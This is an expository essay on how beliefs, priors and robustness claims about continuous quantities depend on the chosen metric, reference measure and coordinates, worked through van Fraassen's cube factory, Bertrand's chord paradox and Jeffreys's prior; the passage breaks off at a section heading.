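# How belief spaces, priors and robustness claims depend on the choice of metric and coordinates

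## Beliefs as probability distributions, and the structure they presuppose

Philosophy, statistics and decision theory usually represent an uncertain agent's beliefs as a probability distribution. The distribution is defined over an *outcome space*, the set of possibilities about which the agent has beliefs, and it gives each proposition a number between 0 and 1 that measures the agent's confidence in it. For a roll of a die, the outcome space has six members and little further structure is needed. For a length or a temperature, it has infinitely many, and people who work with such beliefs soon want to make claims that the laws of probability alone cannot express, such as that an agent spreads its belief evenly, that two agents nearly agree, or that a conclusion would survive a small error in the assumptions. These claims all need further mathematical structure on the outcome space. The evidence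 often does not settle which structure to use, and different choices can lead to different answers.

A simple example comes from van Fraassen's chapter *Indifference* (1989). A factory produces iron cubes with edges of at most 2 cm, and an agent knows nothing else about the next cube. The agent can describe that cube by its edge x, between 0 and 2 cm, or by its volume v = x³, between 0 and 8 cm³. Each edge goes with exactly one volume, so the two descriptions cover the same cubes. (It does no harm to count a cube of edge 0 among them.)

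### From a bare set to coordinates

Given only a bare set, an agent can do little more than tell outcomes apart and, if the set is finite, count them. Even the count depends on what the agent takes the possibilities to be. In *Problems for Probability*, Norton imagines two coins on display, with no information about how they came to lie that way. Someone who classifies the outcomes by number of heads has three possibilities, while someone who tells the coins apart has four.

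To hold probabilities, the agent needs *events*, the subsets of the outcome space to which its beliefs apply. The events must form a sigma-algebra, which means they include the whole space, the complement of each event, and the union of any countable list of events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) sets out the axioms that Andrey Kolmogorov published in 1933. No probability is negative, the whole space has probability 1, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up. Apart from fixing the whole space at 1 and the empty set at 0, these axioms leave the initial assignment open. They also don't use how near outcomes are to one another, so any one-to-one relabelling of the cubes that carries events to events in both directions would preserve every statement about probability.

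A *topology* defines nearness without numerical distances. It determines which sequences of outcomes converge and which functions on the outcome space are continuous, and it can also be used to define convergence of beliefs. In the *weak topology*, distributions converge when the expectation of every bounded continuous function converges. Suppose an agent spreads its belief evenly over edge lengths within 1/n of 1 cm. As n grows, these beliefs converge weakly to certainty that the edge is exactly 1 cm. However, the probabilities of some events do not approach their values under that limiting belief. Each spread-out belief gives probability 0 to "the edge is exactly 1 cm", while the limiting belief gives it probability 1. In *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox*, Sassoli de Bianchi (2026) encounters the same mismatch when approximating arbitrary distributions by step-shaped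 ones, and considers weak convergence the appropriate requirement.

A *metric* d assigns a distance d(a, b) to each pair of outcomes. The distance is zero exactly when a and b are the same outcome, it is the same in both directions, and a detour never shortens it, so d(a, c) ≤ d(a, b) + d(b, c). With a metric, an agent can say that an estimate is "within 0.1 of the truth". Every metric generates a topology, in which a sequence converges when its distances to the limit shrink to zero. Many different metrics generate the same topology, so the topology does not determine the metric.

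A *reference measure* assigns a size to each event, as length does for intervals and counting does for finite sets. A belief is uniform when it gives each event a probability proportional to its size. A reference measure can be defined on the events alone, without a topology or metric, so these structures do not form a sequence in which each requires the one before it.

*Coordinates*, also called a parameterization, label outcomes by numbers. The labels themselves add no structure, but the number line has its own topology, distance |x − y| and notion of length, and people who label the cubes by edge length tend to adopt all three. The choice of coordinates can therefore determine what counts as uniform and what counts as near.

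### Densities and the change of variables

An agent usually expresses beliefs about a continuous quantity as a *density*. The density of a distribution P relative to a reference measure μ is the function f for which P(A) = ∫_A f dμ for every event A. Yan, Mills and colleagues (2026), in *A note on conditional densities, Bayes' rule, and recent criticisms of Bayesian inference*, note that the reference measure is often implicitly Lebesgue measure (ordinary length, area or volume), though it need not be. A density determines a distribution only when combined with its reference measure.

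The consequence shows up as soon as the coordinates change. Let y be a smooth one-to-one function of x. A short interval of width dx around x contains the same outcomes as the matching interval of width dy around y, so the two must hold the same probability: p_Y(y)·|dy| = p_X(x)·|dx|. Dividing by |dy| gives the change-of-variables rule:

p_Y(y) = p_X(x(y)) · |dx/dy|

Suppose a belief about the cube is uniform over the edge length x, with density 1/2 per cm. Since x = v^(1/3), where v is the volume, the factor dx/dv is (1/3)·v^(−2/3), and the density over volume is (1/6)·v^(−2/3). This density is 1/6 per cm³ at a volume of 1 cm³ and 1/24 per cm³ at 8 cm³, and it grows without limit as the volume approaches 0. Both densities describe the same belief, so they give the same probability, 1/2, to an edge below 1 cm, or equivalently a volume below 1 cm³.

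As with cubes, the choice of coordinate matters in Norton's example of the visible spectrum, where wavelength in nanometres times frequency in terahertz is about 300,000. The band from 400 to 500 nm spans 150 THz, and the band from 600 to 700 nm spans only about 70. A belief that gives the two bands equal probability therefore gives the second more than twice as much probability per terahertz as the first.

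Statements about the "most probable" outcome are the most affected by a change of coordinates. Suppose the density over the edge is x/2, which is highest at the largest cube. The rule turns it into (1/6)·v^(−1/3) over volume, which is highest at the smallest. The same belief therefore peaks at opposite ends of the range, depending on whether it is expressed over edge or volume. *Dynamical uncertainty geometry for nonlinear transport* (2026), a paper whose applications include orbit tracking, points out that a region of highest density is ambiguous unless the reference measure changes along with the coordinates. It proposes declaring a reference measure and carrying it through every transformation. The results then agree across coordinates, but they can still change if a different reference measure is chosen at the start.

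Sassoli de Bianchi distinguishes rewriting a belief in a new coordinate from declaring that coordinate uniform. Rewriting the belief with the factor |dx/dy| leaves every probability unchanged, whereas declaring the new coordinate uniform replaces the belief. For example, an agent whose density is flat over volume assigns probability 1/8 to the event "edge below 1 cm", while an agent whose density is flat over edge length assigns it 1/2.

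### One cube, two metrics

We can also measure the distance between two cubes by comparing their edges or their volumes. For cubes with edges x and y, the *edge metric* is |x − y| and the *volume metric* is |x³ − y³|. Both satisfy the conditions for a metric.

| Edges of the two cubes (cm) | Edge metric (cm) | Volume metric (cm³) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.007 |
| 1.9 and 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.141 |
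| 1.0 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 1.0 and 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.744 |

The first two pairs are equally far apart by edge, but by volume the second pair is more than 160 times as far apart as the first. Changing the units would not remove this discrepancy. In the last two rows, the order of the distances depends on the measure used. The cube of edge 1.0 is closer to the cube of edge 1.4 by edge, but closer to the cube of edge 0.5 by volume.

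The same sequences nevertheless converge under both metrics, so the metrics share a topology. This is because when either distance shrinks to zero, so does the other. The volume distance is at most 12 times the edge distance, since x³ − y³ = (x − y)(x² + xy + y²) and the second bracket is at most 12 for edges up to 2 cm. The edge distance is at most the cube root of the volume distance, since x³ is at least y³ + (x − y)³ when x is the larger edge.

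The cubes with edges 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on converge to the cube of edge 0 whether we measure distance by the difference in edge length or in volume, but at different speeds. They come within 0.001 of the limit at the tenth term by volume and only at the thousandth by edge. Under some other metrics, the sequence does not converge at all. For example, setting the distance between any two different cubes to 1 gives a legitimate metric under which this sequence has no limit.

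The choice of metric can also enter through the evidence. When an agent learns an event of positive probability, it divides the probability of each joint event by the probability of what it learned, without using a distance. This division is undefined for an event of probability zero. The agent could instead take the limit of a shrinking series of events with positive probability, but as Yan and colleagues explain, different series can give different limits. Suppose the agent has independent beliefs about two cubes, each flat over edges from 1 to 2 cm, and learns that the cubes are equal in size. If "equal" is the limit of "edges within ε", the common edge is below 1.5 cm with probability 1/2. If it is the limit of "volumes within ε", the probability is 2/3, because a fixed tolerance in volume allows a wider range of edge differences among small cubes. Yan and colleagues answer that Bayesian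 inference conditions on a declared variable and never on a bare event of probability zero. This removes the contradiction but requires the agent to say which variable it observed.

### Three questions about an agent's beliefs

A *prior* is the distribution an agent holds before the evidence in question. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood (how probable each hypothesis makes the evidence) and rescales the product to sum to 1. Some agents have no single prior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) asks whether one's confidence that the world will have warmed by more than four degrees by 2080 should be 0.75, and if so, why not 0.75001. A *credal set*, the philosopher Isaac Levi's term, is a set of probability distributions that together represent one agent's uncertain belief.

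A conclusion or decision is *robust* if it changes little, or stays good enough, under small changes to the assumptions. Suppose a buyer estimates how much iron a cube contains and claims that the estimate is robust to errors of 0.1. The claim has no definite meaning until someone says how to measure the error. If it means 0.1 cm of edge length, the estimate can be off by over 1.1 cm³ for the largest cube, about a seventh of its iron, but by less than 0.02 cm³ for a cube with a 0.2 cm edge. If it means 0.1 cm³ of volume, the same error corresponds to less than 0.01 cm of edge length at the top of the range and more than 0.4 cm at the bottom.

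With these terms in hand, three questions come apart which discussions of neutral or robust belief often run together.

The events largely determine which beliefs an agent can hold. For the cube, it makes no difference whether these beliefs are about edge length or volume, since every distribution over one is also a distribution over the other. The choice of coordinates matters if the agent restricts its beliefs further. For example, a rule that admits only bounded densities would admit the belief that is flat over edge length when its density is written in terms of edge length, but reject the same belief when it is written in terms of volume.

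The prior is the starting belief. The best-known proposal for choosing it is the *principle of indifference*, which John Maynard Keynes named in 1921. It gives equal probability to possibilities when one has no reason to discriminate between them. On a continuous space, the principle assigns probabilities only after one chooses a reference measure.

How near two beliefs are depends on how we measure the distance between them. Suppose one agent is certain that a cube's edge is 1.9 cm and another is certain that it is 2.0 cm. Their beliefs differ by 0.1 cm in edge length, or by 1.141 cm³ in volume. If we compare only the probabilities they assign to events, they disagree as completely as two agents can.

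Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. An agent could reasonably start with a uniform prior over edge length, because the machine that cuts the cubes has an edge setting, and judge nearness by volume, because it pays for iron by weight. Showing that its prior is arbitrary would not undermine its choice of metric. People confuse the questions mainly because a single choice of coordinates, made for convenience, tends to settle the second and third at once.

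Sassoli de Bianchi proves that no probability distribution on the interval from 0 to 2 stays the same under every operation that cuts the interval into pieces, stretches or compresses them, and glues them back in any order. A distribution that stays the same whenever pieces of equal length are swapped must be uniform. But compressing the part from 0 to 1 into the part from 0 to 1/2 puts probability 1/2 there, where a uniform distribution allows only 1/4. The result limits what pure reasoning can contribute, because it shows that indifference always presupposes a notion of size. Stretching can also move any two points inside the interval to any other two, so a metric that stayed the same under every stretching would have to put all of those points equally far apart.

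Some choices of metric or measure can be justified. Sassoli de Bianchi points out that for straight lines thrown at random onto a plane, only one measure (up to a constant factor) stays the same under all shifts and rotations, and the symmetry of the physical set-up is a reason to use it. The iron buyer has a different reason for measuring in volume, which is what an error costs. Where neither kind of reason is available, it matters how much structure a conclusion uses. A conclusion that uses only events still holds however the outcomes are relabelled, and one that uses only convergence still holds when volume replaces edge length. A conclusion that relies on a particular distance, or on a density being flat, needs a defence of the metric or measure behind it.

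## Bertrand's paradox and the choice of coordinates

An agent whose belief is flat over edge length and one whose belief is flat over volume disagree about the next cube, and both can claim to have followed the principle of indifference. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the best-known conflict of this kind in 1889, in support of the view that the principle does not apply when there are infinitely many possibilities. Draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, and let someone pick a chord of that circle at random. How probable is it that the chord is longer than the triangle's sides? (Bertrand first asked about a shorter chord but went straight on to work out the answer for a longer one, and later writers have kept to that version.)

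### Three procedures, three answers

In a circle of radius 1, each side of the inscribed equilateral triangle is √3 long and lies 1/2 from the centre. By Pythagoras's theorem, a chord at distance r from the centre has length 2√(1 − r²), so it is longer than the triangle's side exactly when r is below 1/2. The probability that a chord is longer than the side therefore depends only on how an agent spreads its belief over r.

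One procedure picks a point on the circumference and then a direction from it. The chord makes an angle β with the diameter through that point, and belief is flat over β from −90° to 90°. The chord is long when β is within 30° of zero, which covers 60° of the 180°, so the probability is 1/3. Since r = |sin β|, the change-of-variables rule gives r the density (2/π)/√(1 − r²).

Another procedure picks a radius, then a point along it with flat belief, and draws the chord that crosses the radius there at a right angle. Then r has a flat density of 1, and the probability is 1/2. The agent can instead pick the chord's midpoint, with belief flat over the area of the disc. A fraction r² of the disc's area lies within distance r of the centre, so r has density 2r, and the probability is 1/4.

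| What the procedure picks | Flat coordinate | Density of r | Probability of a long chord | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint and direction | angle β | (2/π)/√(1 − r²) | 1/3 | 1.27 |
| Point on a radius | r | 1 | 1/2 | 1.57 |
| Midpoint in the disc | r² | 2r | 1/4 | 1.33 |

The beliefs differ in more than the probability Bertrand asked for. The endpoint procedure produces long chords more often than the midpoint procedure, but its chords are shorter on average.

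Caputo and Buonocore (2025), in *On Bertrand's Paradox and a Bridge Between the Principle of Indifference*, discuss another procedure that looks nothing like these. It picks one end of the chord, draws the diameter from there, and picks a point along that diameter with flat belief. It then moves from that point at right angles to the diameter, towards a side chosen by coin toss, until it meets the circle at the chord's other end. The answer is 1/4, as in the midpoint procedure. In both procedures the squared length of the chord is flat between 0 and 4, so they give the same probability to every range of lengths. The physical details of a procedure affect the answer only by determining which coordinate is flat.

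Some writers have tried to rule out answers before choosing among them. Shackel (2007), in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, rejects the midpoint procedure because all diameters share one midpoint, which has no area, so the set of diameters gets probability zero. Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, avoids this problem by excluding diameters, which changes none of the three answers. Shackel's objection also seems to apply to every procedure in the table, since all three densities give r = 0 probability zero. Rizza (2017), in *A Study of Mathematical Determination through Bertrand's Paradox*, defends a different objection, due to Darrell Rowbottom, that each procedure draws only from some of the chords, such as those through one fixed point. But an agent can first pick the fixed point at random, and the answer stays the same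 because the circle is symmetric.

Bertrand blamed the paradox on infinity, but it persists even when there are finitely many chords to count. *A Discretization of Bertrand's Paradox* (2026) restates the problem with finite sets of chords, from which one picks uniformly. If we mark 60 equally spaced points on the circle and join every pair, 570 of the 1,770 chords are long, or 32%, and the share tends to 1/3 as the number of points grows. If we instead take 60 equally spaced directions and draw 20 equally spaced parallel chords in each, exactly half of the 1,200 chords are long. Counting settles the probability once we have chosen a finite set, but the answer depends on that choice because these two sets space their chords evenly in different senses.

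### The same conflict in the cube factory

Van Fraassen's cube factory has the same structure with simpler arithmetic. The probability that a cube's edge is at most 1 cm is 1/2 if belief is flat over edge length, 1/4 if it is flat over face area, and 1/8 if it is flat over volume. The face-area value follows because such a cube has a face of at most 1 cm² out of a possible 4 cm². Belief that is flat over the k-th power of the edge gives (1/2)^k, which can take any value strictly between 0 and 1 as k varies over the positive numbers. The radius and midpoint procedures disagree in the same way as edge and face, because they are flat over r and r² respectively.

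Schwarz, in *Simplicity and indifference*, says the principle of indifference demands that propositions which are similar in a certain respect get equal prior probability, and that the tricky part is explaining what counts as similar. A metric is one way to do this. If an agent can say how far apart any two cubes are, perhaps it can work out which belief treats all cubes evenly.

### Building a uniform measure from a metric

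Dembski (1990), in *Uniform Probability*, turned this idea into a general construction for compact metric spaces, which include every closed and bounded range of numbers. For each small distance ε, the construction takes a largest possible set of points that are all more than ε apart. This set is always finite, so a uniform distribution on it gives each point equal weight. If these distributions converge in the weak topology to the same limit as ε shrinks to zero, whichever sets are chosen, that limit is the space's uniform probability.

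Under the edge metric, cubes spaced 0.01 cm apart have edges of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 2 cm. Of these 201 cubes, 101 (50.2%) have an edge of at most 1 cm. Under the volume metric, there are 801 cubes spaced 0.01 cm³ apart, and 101 of them (12.6%) have an edge of at most 1 cm. As the spacing shrinks, the shares tend to 1/2 and 1/8. Measuring distance by face area, |x² − y²|, gives 1/4. For chords at distances r and s from the centre, the metrics |arcsin r − arcsin s|, |r − s| and |r² − s²| reproduce Bertrand's 1/3, 1/2 and 1/4 respectively.

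The edge and volume metrics share a topology, so two agents can agree about which sequences of cubes converge and still derive different uniform beliefs. They do not need to agree on units to derive the same ones, because doubling all distances does not change Dembski's limit.

*What is the Uniform Distribution?* (Leinster, 2021) constructs a uniform distribution from a metric differently from Dembski. It starts from a family of measures of how spread out a distribution is, which take the distances between points into account. A single distribution maximises all of them, but it changes with the unit of length, so Leinster enlarges the space without limit and takes the distribution that the maximisers approach. *The maximum entropy of a metric space* (2019), the paper behind this proposal, calls the result the uniform measure. (Leinster also notes a connection with Jeffreys's prior, a measure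 derived from a statistical model.) On an interval, the uniform measure agrees with ordinary length, as Dembski's does, so the edge and volume metrics again yield 1/2 and 1/8. The two constructions agree here, and the conflict comes from the choice of metric.

Even with a metric, the uniform belief does not always look neutral. Suppose the factory makes only cubes with edges 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, plus the limiting cube of edge 0. By Dembski's construction, the uniform belief is certainty that the edge is 0, because almost all the evenly spaced points lie near that end. In Leinster's example of a lollipop, a disc with an infinitely thin stick attached, the stick gets probability zero. Dembski also builds a set of numbers between 0 and 2 that has no uniform probability. Its points cluster near 0 at some scales and near 1 at others, so the equal-weight belief keeps alternating between near-certainty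 of 0 and near-certainty of 1 as ε shrinks. These constructions define even treatment, but they do not show that an ignorant agent must hold the resulting belief.

### Brentano's unstated metric

The philosopher Franz Brentano's early attempt to solve the chord problem relied on an unstated metric. He claimed to have a solution but never published it. *Brentano's Solution to Bertrand's Paradox* (Shackel, 2024) reconstructs it from manuscripts of 1915 and 1917 that Adrian Maître recovered from Brentano's archive. Brentano thought that the midpoint answer, 1/4, was right, and that the other two procedures go wrong by extending a result for some chords to all chords.

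The radius procedure starts with the chords that cross one diameter at right angles, half of which are long, and then rotates the diameter to cover the rest. The midpoints of the short chords lie on average 3/4 of a radius from the centre and those of the long chords 1/4, so the short chords travel on average three times as far during the rotation. Brentano therefore multiplied the short chords' share by 3, which changes the odds of long to short from 1:1 to 1:3 and the probability of a long chord from 1/2 to 1/4.

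The distance in this argument seems to be the arc that a chord's midpoint travels. But Shackel points out that the same reasoning applies to the endpoint procedure, where it turns odds of 1:2 into 1:6 and gives a probability of 1/7. Brentano instead used a factor of 3/2 for that case, which gives 1/4, but did not explain where the factor came from. Shackel could not find a satisfactory metric that would explain it.

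The factor of 3 is right only when midpoints are evenly spread along the radius. Weighting each chord by its distance from the centre gives exactly 1/4 for the radius procedure and 1 − √3/2, or about 0.13, for the endpoint procedure, so the two still conflict. A weight of π·r·√(1 − r²) would turn the endpoint density into the midpoint density. But some weight can turn any positive density into any other, so a correction isn't supported just because it produces 1/4. Brentano needed a reason why distance travelled under rotation should matter to the probability, and Shackel doubts there is one.

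### Separating the questions

Bertrand's three answers may belong to three different questions. Marinoff (1994), in *A Resolution of Bertrand's Paradox*, argues that Bertrand posed the problem vaguely, and that each clearly stated version has one consistent answer. The versions differ in how the chord is produced, for example whether the procedure starts on the circumference, outside the circle or inside it. Marinoff lists seven versions and allows that there may be infinitely many. Caputo and Buonocore similarly argue that the physical device that produces the chord determines the set of outcomes and the measure on it, so all of Bertrand's solutions are equally valid.

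This removes the contradiction, but it also makes the principle unnecessary for most of its intended purpose, an objection that van Fraassen raised and Shackel presses against Marinoff. The principle was supposed to supply the probabilities missing from an incomplete description. If someone must first tell the agent which quantity has a flat distribution, the agent hardly needs a principle. Marinoff could answer that the agent still uses indifference to infer, from knowing which quantity the procedure picks, that belief about it should be flat. That seems right, but it gives the principle a much smaller role. An agent who knows that the cutting machine has an edge setting can make this inference. Van Fraassen's agent knows only that no edge exceeds 2 cm, and so, on Marinoff's account, would have to find out more.

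### Jaynes's symmetries

In 1973 the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed that the answer should not depend on the circle's size, its position or the observer's orientation, because Bertrand specified none of them. His method, which he called the principle of transformation groups, is to find the distributions that keep the same form under every change in the details a problem leaves unspecified. The derivation below follows Drory.

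For a random chord of a circle of radius R, let f(r, θ) be the probability density per unit area of the chord's midpoint, where r is the midpoint's distance from the centre and θ is its direction.

1. **Rotation.** Turning the observer must change nothing, so f cannot depend on θ.
2. **Scaling.** Draw a smaller circle of radius aR around the same centre. A straight line that crosses both circles makes a chord in each, with the same midpoint. The belief about chords of the small circle must therefore match the belief about the large one in two ways: as the part of it that falls inside the small circle, and as a shrunken copy of the whole. This gives the equation a²f(ar) = 2πf(r)·∫₀^{aR} f(u)u du, whose solutions are f(r) = q·r^(q−2)/(2πR^q) for a positive constant q.
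3. **Translation.** Move the circle sideways by a distance b. A line at distance r from the old centre is at distance |r − b·cos θ| from the new one. If the density is to keep its form for every b, then r^(q−1) must equal |r − b·cos θ|^(q−1), and this requires q = 1.

After the second step, the probability of a long chord is (1/2)^q, the same formula as for a cube with a uniform prior on the q-th power of its side length. The radius procedure corresponds to q = 1 and the midpoint procedure to q = 2. The second step rules out the endpoint procedure because its density is not a power of r. The third step leaves only q = 1, which gives a probability of 1/2. Jaynes also threw long straws at a circle on the floor and found chords consistent with this distribution.

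Drory objects that the argument already assumes the chords come from thrown straws. When the circle moves, a straw stays where it is, and its chord in the new circle has a new midpoint. If one instead throws darts, each marking the midpoint of a chord, a dart also stays where it is when the circle moves, but it now marks the midpoint of a different chord. The density at a point must then be the same whichever circle one measures from, so f is constant, q = 2, and the answer is 1/4.

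Describing the chord by angles also gives the endpoint answer. An experimenter spins a needle to choose a point on the circumference, then spins it again to choose the direction of the chord. Changes of scale and position do not affect angles. If the direction the experimenter faces at each spin does not matter either, the density must be constant in both angles, and the probability is 1/3.

Drory describes another way to get 1/3. The experimenter balances a pointed stick, as long as the diameter, upright on the circumference and lets it fall. If it falls across the circle, it selects a chord directly. The circle can now be moved only in ways that keep the point of release on its edge, and invariance under these moves makes the angle of fall uniformly distributed. In 700 trials the stick fell across the circle 363 times, and 123 of those chords were long, a share of 0.339. The expected number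 of long chords would be about 181 if the probability were 1/2 and about 91 if it were 1/4, with a typical chance variation of under 10, so the result rules out both for this way of dropping a stick. But the experiment only shows how sticks fall, as Jaynes's only shows how thrown straws land, and neither could establish what "at random" means in Bertrand's question.

A defender of Jaynes could say that these symmetries share only their names with his. The needle argument lets the two zero directions turn independently, which is a stronger demand than turning the whole circle, and the falling-stick argument allows only shifts that keep one point on the edge. If the random thing is a straight line in the plane, shifts and rotations single out Jaynes's measure, and the answer is 1/2. But the defender then concedes Drory's main point, that one has to say what kind of thing is random before "translation"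 has a definite mathematical meaning. A chord is equally a piece of a line and a pair of points on a circle, and Bertrand did not say which to move. Shackel makes the related criticism of Jaynes that Bertrand asked about any circle, and nothing in the question requires chords of different circles to lie along the same lines.

### Averaging over ways of choosing

One might also apply the principle of indifference to the procedure that generates the chord, since that is unknown too. Giving Bertrand's three procedures equal weight yields (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4)/3 = 13/36. But the procedure that Caputo and Buonocore discuss has as good a claim to be included, and adding it changes the average to 1/3, even though it produces exactly the same distribution of lengths as the procedure that gives 1/4. The result therefore depends on how we divide up the possible procedures, just as it depended on how we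 divided up the possible chords.

Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi (2014), in *Solving the hard problem of Bertrand's paradox*, average over a much larger collection. They separate the "easy" problem of saying what physical thing is random from the "hard" problem of saying what it means for nobody to control how it is thrown. For a stick, they describe each way of tossing by a probability density over its position x, measured across the circle from 0 to 2. They divide this range into n equal cells and give equal weight to each of the 2ⁿ − 1 densities that take the same constant value on some of the cells and are zero on the rest.

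With two cells there are three densities: all the probability in the left cell, all in the right, or half in each. The left cell's probabilities are then 1, 0 and 1/2, which average to 1/2. For any n, the average provably agrees with the flat density. The answer to Bertrand's question is therefore 1/2 for a thrown stick and, by similar reasoning, 1/3 for two pebbles thrown at the circumference and 1/4 for one pebble that lands inside the disc and marks the chord's midpoint.

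In a 2024 book, Shackel objected that this result looks trivial, since the average is flat at every stage and the limit adds nothing. A more serious objection was that there are infinitely many ways to weight the possible densities and no uniquely uniform one, so the paradox returns in the choice of weighting. Sassoli de Bianchi replied in October 2026 that no unique weighting is needed. A weighting has the flat density as its average if it gives equal weight to a density and to every rearrangement made by cutting the range into equal cells and shuffling them. Shuffling the cells leaves such a weighting unchanged, so every cell must have the same average probability.

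The companion paper *Are quantum measurements universal?* (2026) considers weightings that respect all these rearrangements at every level of fineness. It shows that if such a weighting uses only distributions that give no single point a positive probability, it must put all its weight on the flat distribution. Richer weightings exist, but they must include distributions that give some single points positive probability. An even-handed average over all the smooth ways of tossing a stick is therefore impossible.

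The reply meets the objection about weightings, but "equal cells" are equal only in a chosen coordinate. In the cube factory, using two cells of equal edge length gives an average probability of 1/2 for an edge below 1 cm. Using eight cells of equal volume, and averaging over the 255 possible densities, gives 1/8. Sassoli de Bianchi concedes this and holds that the cell size has to come from a physical model of what is random. Such a model exists for a stick on a plane, but not for cubes about which the agent knows only the largest edge, so the average for the cubes depends on the coordinate the agent used to draw the cells.

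### Labelling invariance

In *Defusing Bertrand's Paradox*, Gyenis and Rédei (2012) attribute the mistake to an expectation about labels. They formulate the principle of indifference with the *Haar measure*, which is defined on a group, a set whose members can be combined and undone, as rotations can. On a compact group, the Haar measure is the only probability measure that stays the same when every member is combined with the same fixed member. For the rotations of a circle, it gives arcs of equal length equal probability.

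They then define *labelling invariance*, which roughly requires that when one relabels the outcomes of one such space as those of another, the two Haar measures assign corresponding events the same value. They show that this requirement fails and read Bertrand's paradox as the proof.

The cubes illustrate the failure. If we put edge lengths from 0 to 2 cm on a dial, so that 2 wraps round to 0 and adding 0.5 to 1.8 gives 0.3, the dial's Haar measure is flat over edge length. If we put volumes from 0 to 8 cm³ on another dial, its Haar measure is flat over volume. Cubing maps edge lengths to volumes one to one, but it does not turn the flat measure on edge length into the flat measure on volume.

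On this reading, relabelling changes no probabilities. A belief that is uniform in edge length assigns every event the same probability when it is rewritten in terms of volume. A contradiction arises only if one also expects those probabilities to match the volume dial's own Haar measure. Gyenis and Rédei therefore argue that the paradox undermines neither the principle of indifference nor the classical interpretation of probability, which defines probabilities through equally possible cases. They also reject Sorin Bangu's proposal to block the paradox by allowing only relabellings that preserve randomness, arguing that it can succeed only trivially.

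This explains well why the mathematics is consistent, but it is less helpful to an agent deciding what to believe about the next cube, because the agent has no basis for choosing between the two dials. Gyenis and Rédei accept a version of this limit, arguing that no way of specifying the principle could establish that the classical interpretation describes the world accurately or predicts successfully. Dembski's construction recovers the Haar measure of a compact group from any metric that the group's shifts preserve, so on such spaces choosing a group plays the same role as choosing a metric.

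### Whether the principle survives

Shackel (2007) argues that the set of chords has no natural measure of its own that an agent could use to be indifferent between chords. The agent has to borrow a measure by matching chords with numbers or points, but there are infinitely many ways to do that, and nothing in Bertrand's question favours one of them. The principle of indifference was supposed to be enough to answer any such question. Because it gives contradictory answers here, Shackel concludes that the paradox still refutes the principle.

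Shackel adds the condition that we want to keep *countable additivity*, the rule that probabilities add up over infinite lists of mutually exclusive events as well as finite ones. Dropping this rule probably would not help by itself. The cube contradiction comes from dividing the range into two equal intervals of edge length, which gives 1/2, and into eight equal intervals of volume, which gives 1/8. Finite addition is enough to derive both values. To avoid the contradiction, the agent must also decline to apply the principle to ranges of a continuous quantity, which was Bertrand's own position.

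Shackel (2024), in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, a book with the same title as the earlier paper, treats the paradox as a general threat to probabilities on continuous spaces. The paper on Brentano, from the same year, explains why abandoning the principle is also difficult. If the principle were false, two events could have different probabilities for an agent with no reason to discriminate between them, which Shackel finds senseless. The principle therefore seems necessarily true, but it also seems necessarily false, because it seems to imply that 1/3, 1/2 and 1/4 are equal.

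Both halves of this puzzle have a premise that one can question. The derivation of the contradiction assumes that the agent has no reason to discriminate between equal stretches of edge or between equal stretches of volume. No single probability distribution can give equal probabilities to equal stretches of both edge and volume, so a defender of the principle can say that its condition never holds for both at once. This avoids the contradiction, but the principle then does not determine which of the two to use. The argument that the principle is necessarily true assumes that an ignorant agent has a definite probability for each event. If the agent has none, two events can be on a par without being equally probable. Imprecise responses to the paradox start from this possibility.

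A weaker version of the principle avoids the contradiction. According to *The Principles of Probability* (2025), indifference can narrow down the possible distributions without selecting one. For the chord, it requires only that rotating the circle make no difference to the probabilities. All three of Bertrand's answers meet that requirement, and the book proves that every other number from 0 to 1 does too, because an agent can put as much probability as it likes on chords near the centre and still treat all directions alike. In the cube factory, no symmetry of the problem exchanges small cubes with large ones, so the weaker principle seems to allow every distribution over their sizes.

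## Priors designed to survive a change of representation

An agent that wants a definite prior over cube sizes needs a way to weight the hypotheses that doesn't depend on how they are labeled. Statisticians have based the weights on how easily data from the experiment that will test the hypotheses could distinguish between them. Computer scientists have based them on the length of the shortest program that expresses each hypothesis. Both methods remove all or nearly all of the dependence on coordinates, but the agent has to choose an experiment or a computer instead.

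### Jeffreys's prior

Suppose a coin lands heads with an unknown probability θ, which we will call its bias. Write p(x|θ) for the likelihood of data x. The *Fisher information* measures how sensitive the predicted data are to θ:

I(θ) = E[(d log p(x|θ)/dθ)²]

The expectation is an average over data generated with θ as the true bias. In 1946 the geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior with density proportional to √I(θ). With several parameters, I(θ) is a matrix, and the density is proportional to the square root of its determinant.

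To see why this prior survives a change of coordinates, let φ be a smooth one-to-one function of θ. By the chain rule, d log p/dφ = (d log p/dθ)·(dθ/dφ). Squaring both sides and taking expectations gives I(φ) = I(θ)·(dθ/dφ)², and so

√I(φ) = √I(θ) · |dθ/dφ|

This is the same factor that converts any density from one coordinate to another, so applying Jeffreys's rule directly to φ gives the same prior as applying it to θ and then converting the result to φ.

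*Maximizing the information learned from finite data selects a simple model* (Mattingly, Transtrum and colleagues, 2017) gives the Fisher information for m tosses of the coin as m/(θ(1 − θ)). When we rescale its square root to integrate to 1, m cancels, which leaves the prior density 1/(π√(θ(1 − θ))).

| Belief about the coin | Density over θ | Probability that θ is below 0.1 | Probability that θ is between 0.45 and 0.55 |
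|---|---|---|---|
| Flat in θ | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Flat in θ² | 2θ | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Jeffreys's prior | 1/(π√(θ(1 − θ))) | 0.205 | 0.064 |

The two flat beliefs conflict in the same way as the flat beliefs about cubes. Jeffreys's rule gives 0.205 whether the agent starts from θ or from θ². But it also gives a probability of about 41% that the coin lands the same way more than nine times in ten, which would be a strange belief about an ordinary coin.

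### Counting distinguishable coins

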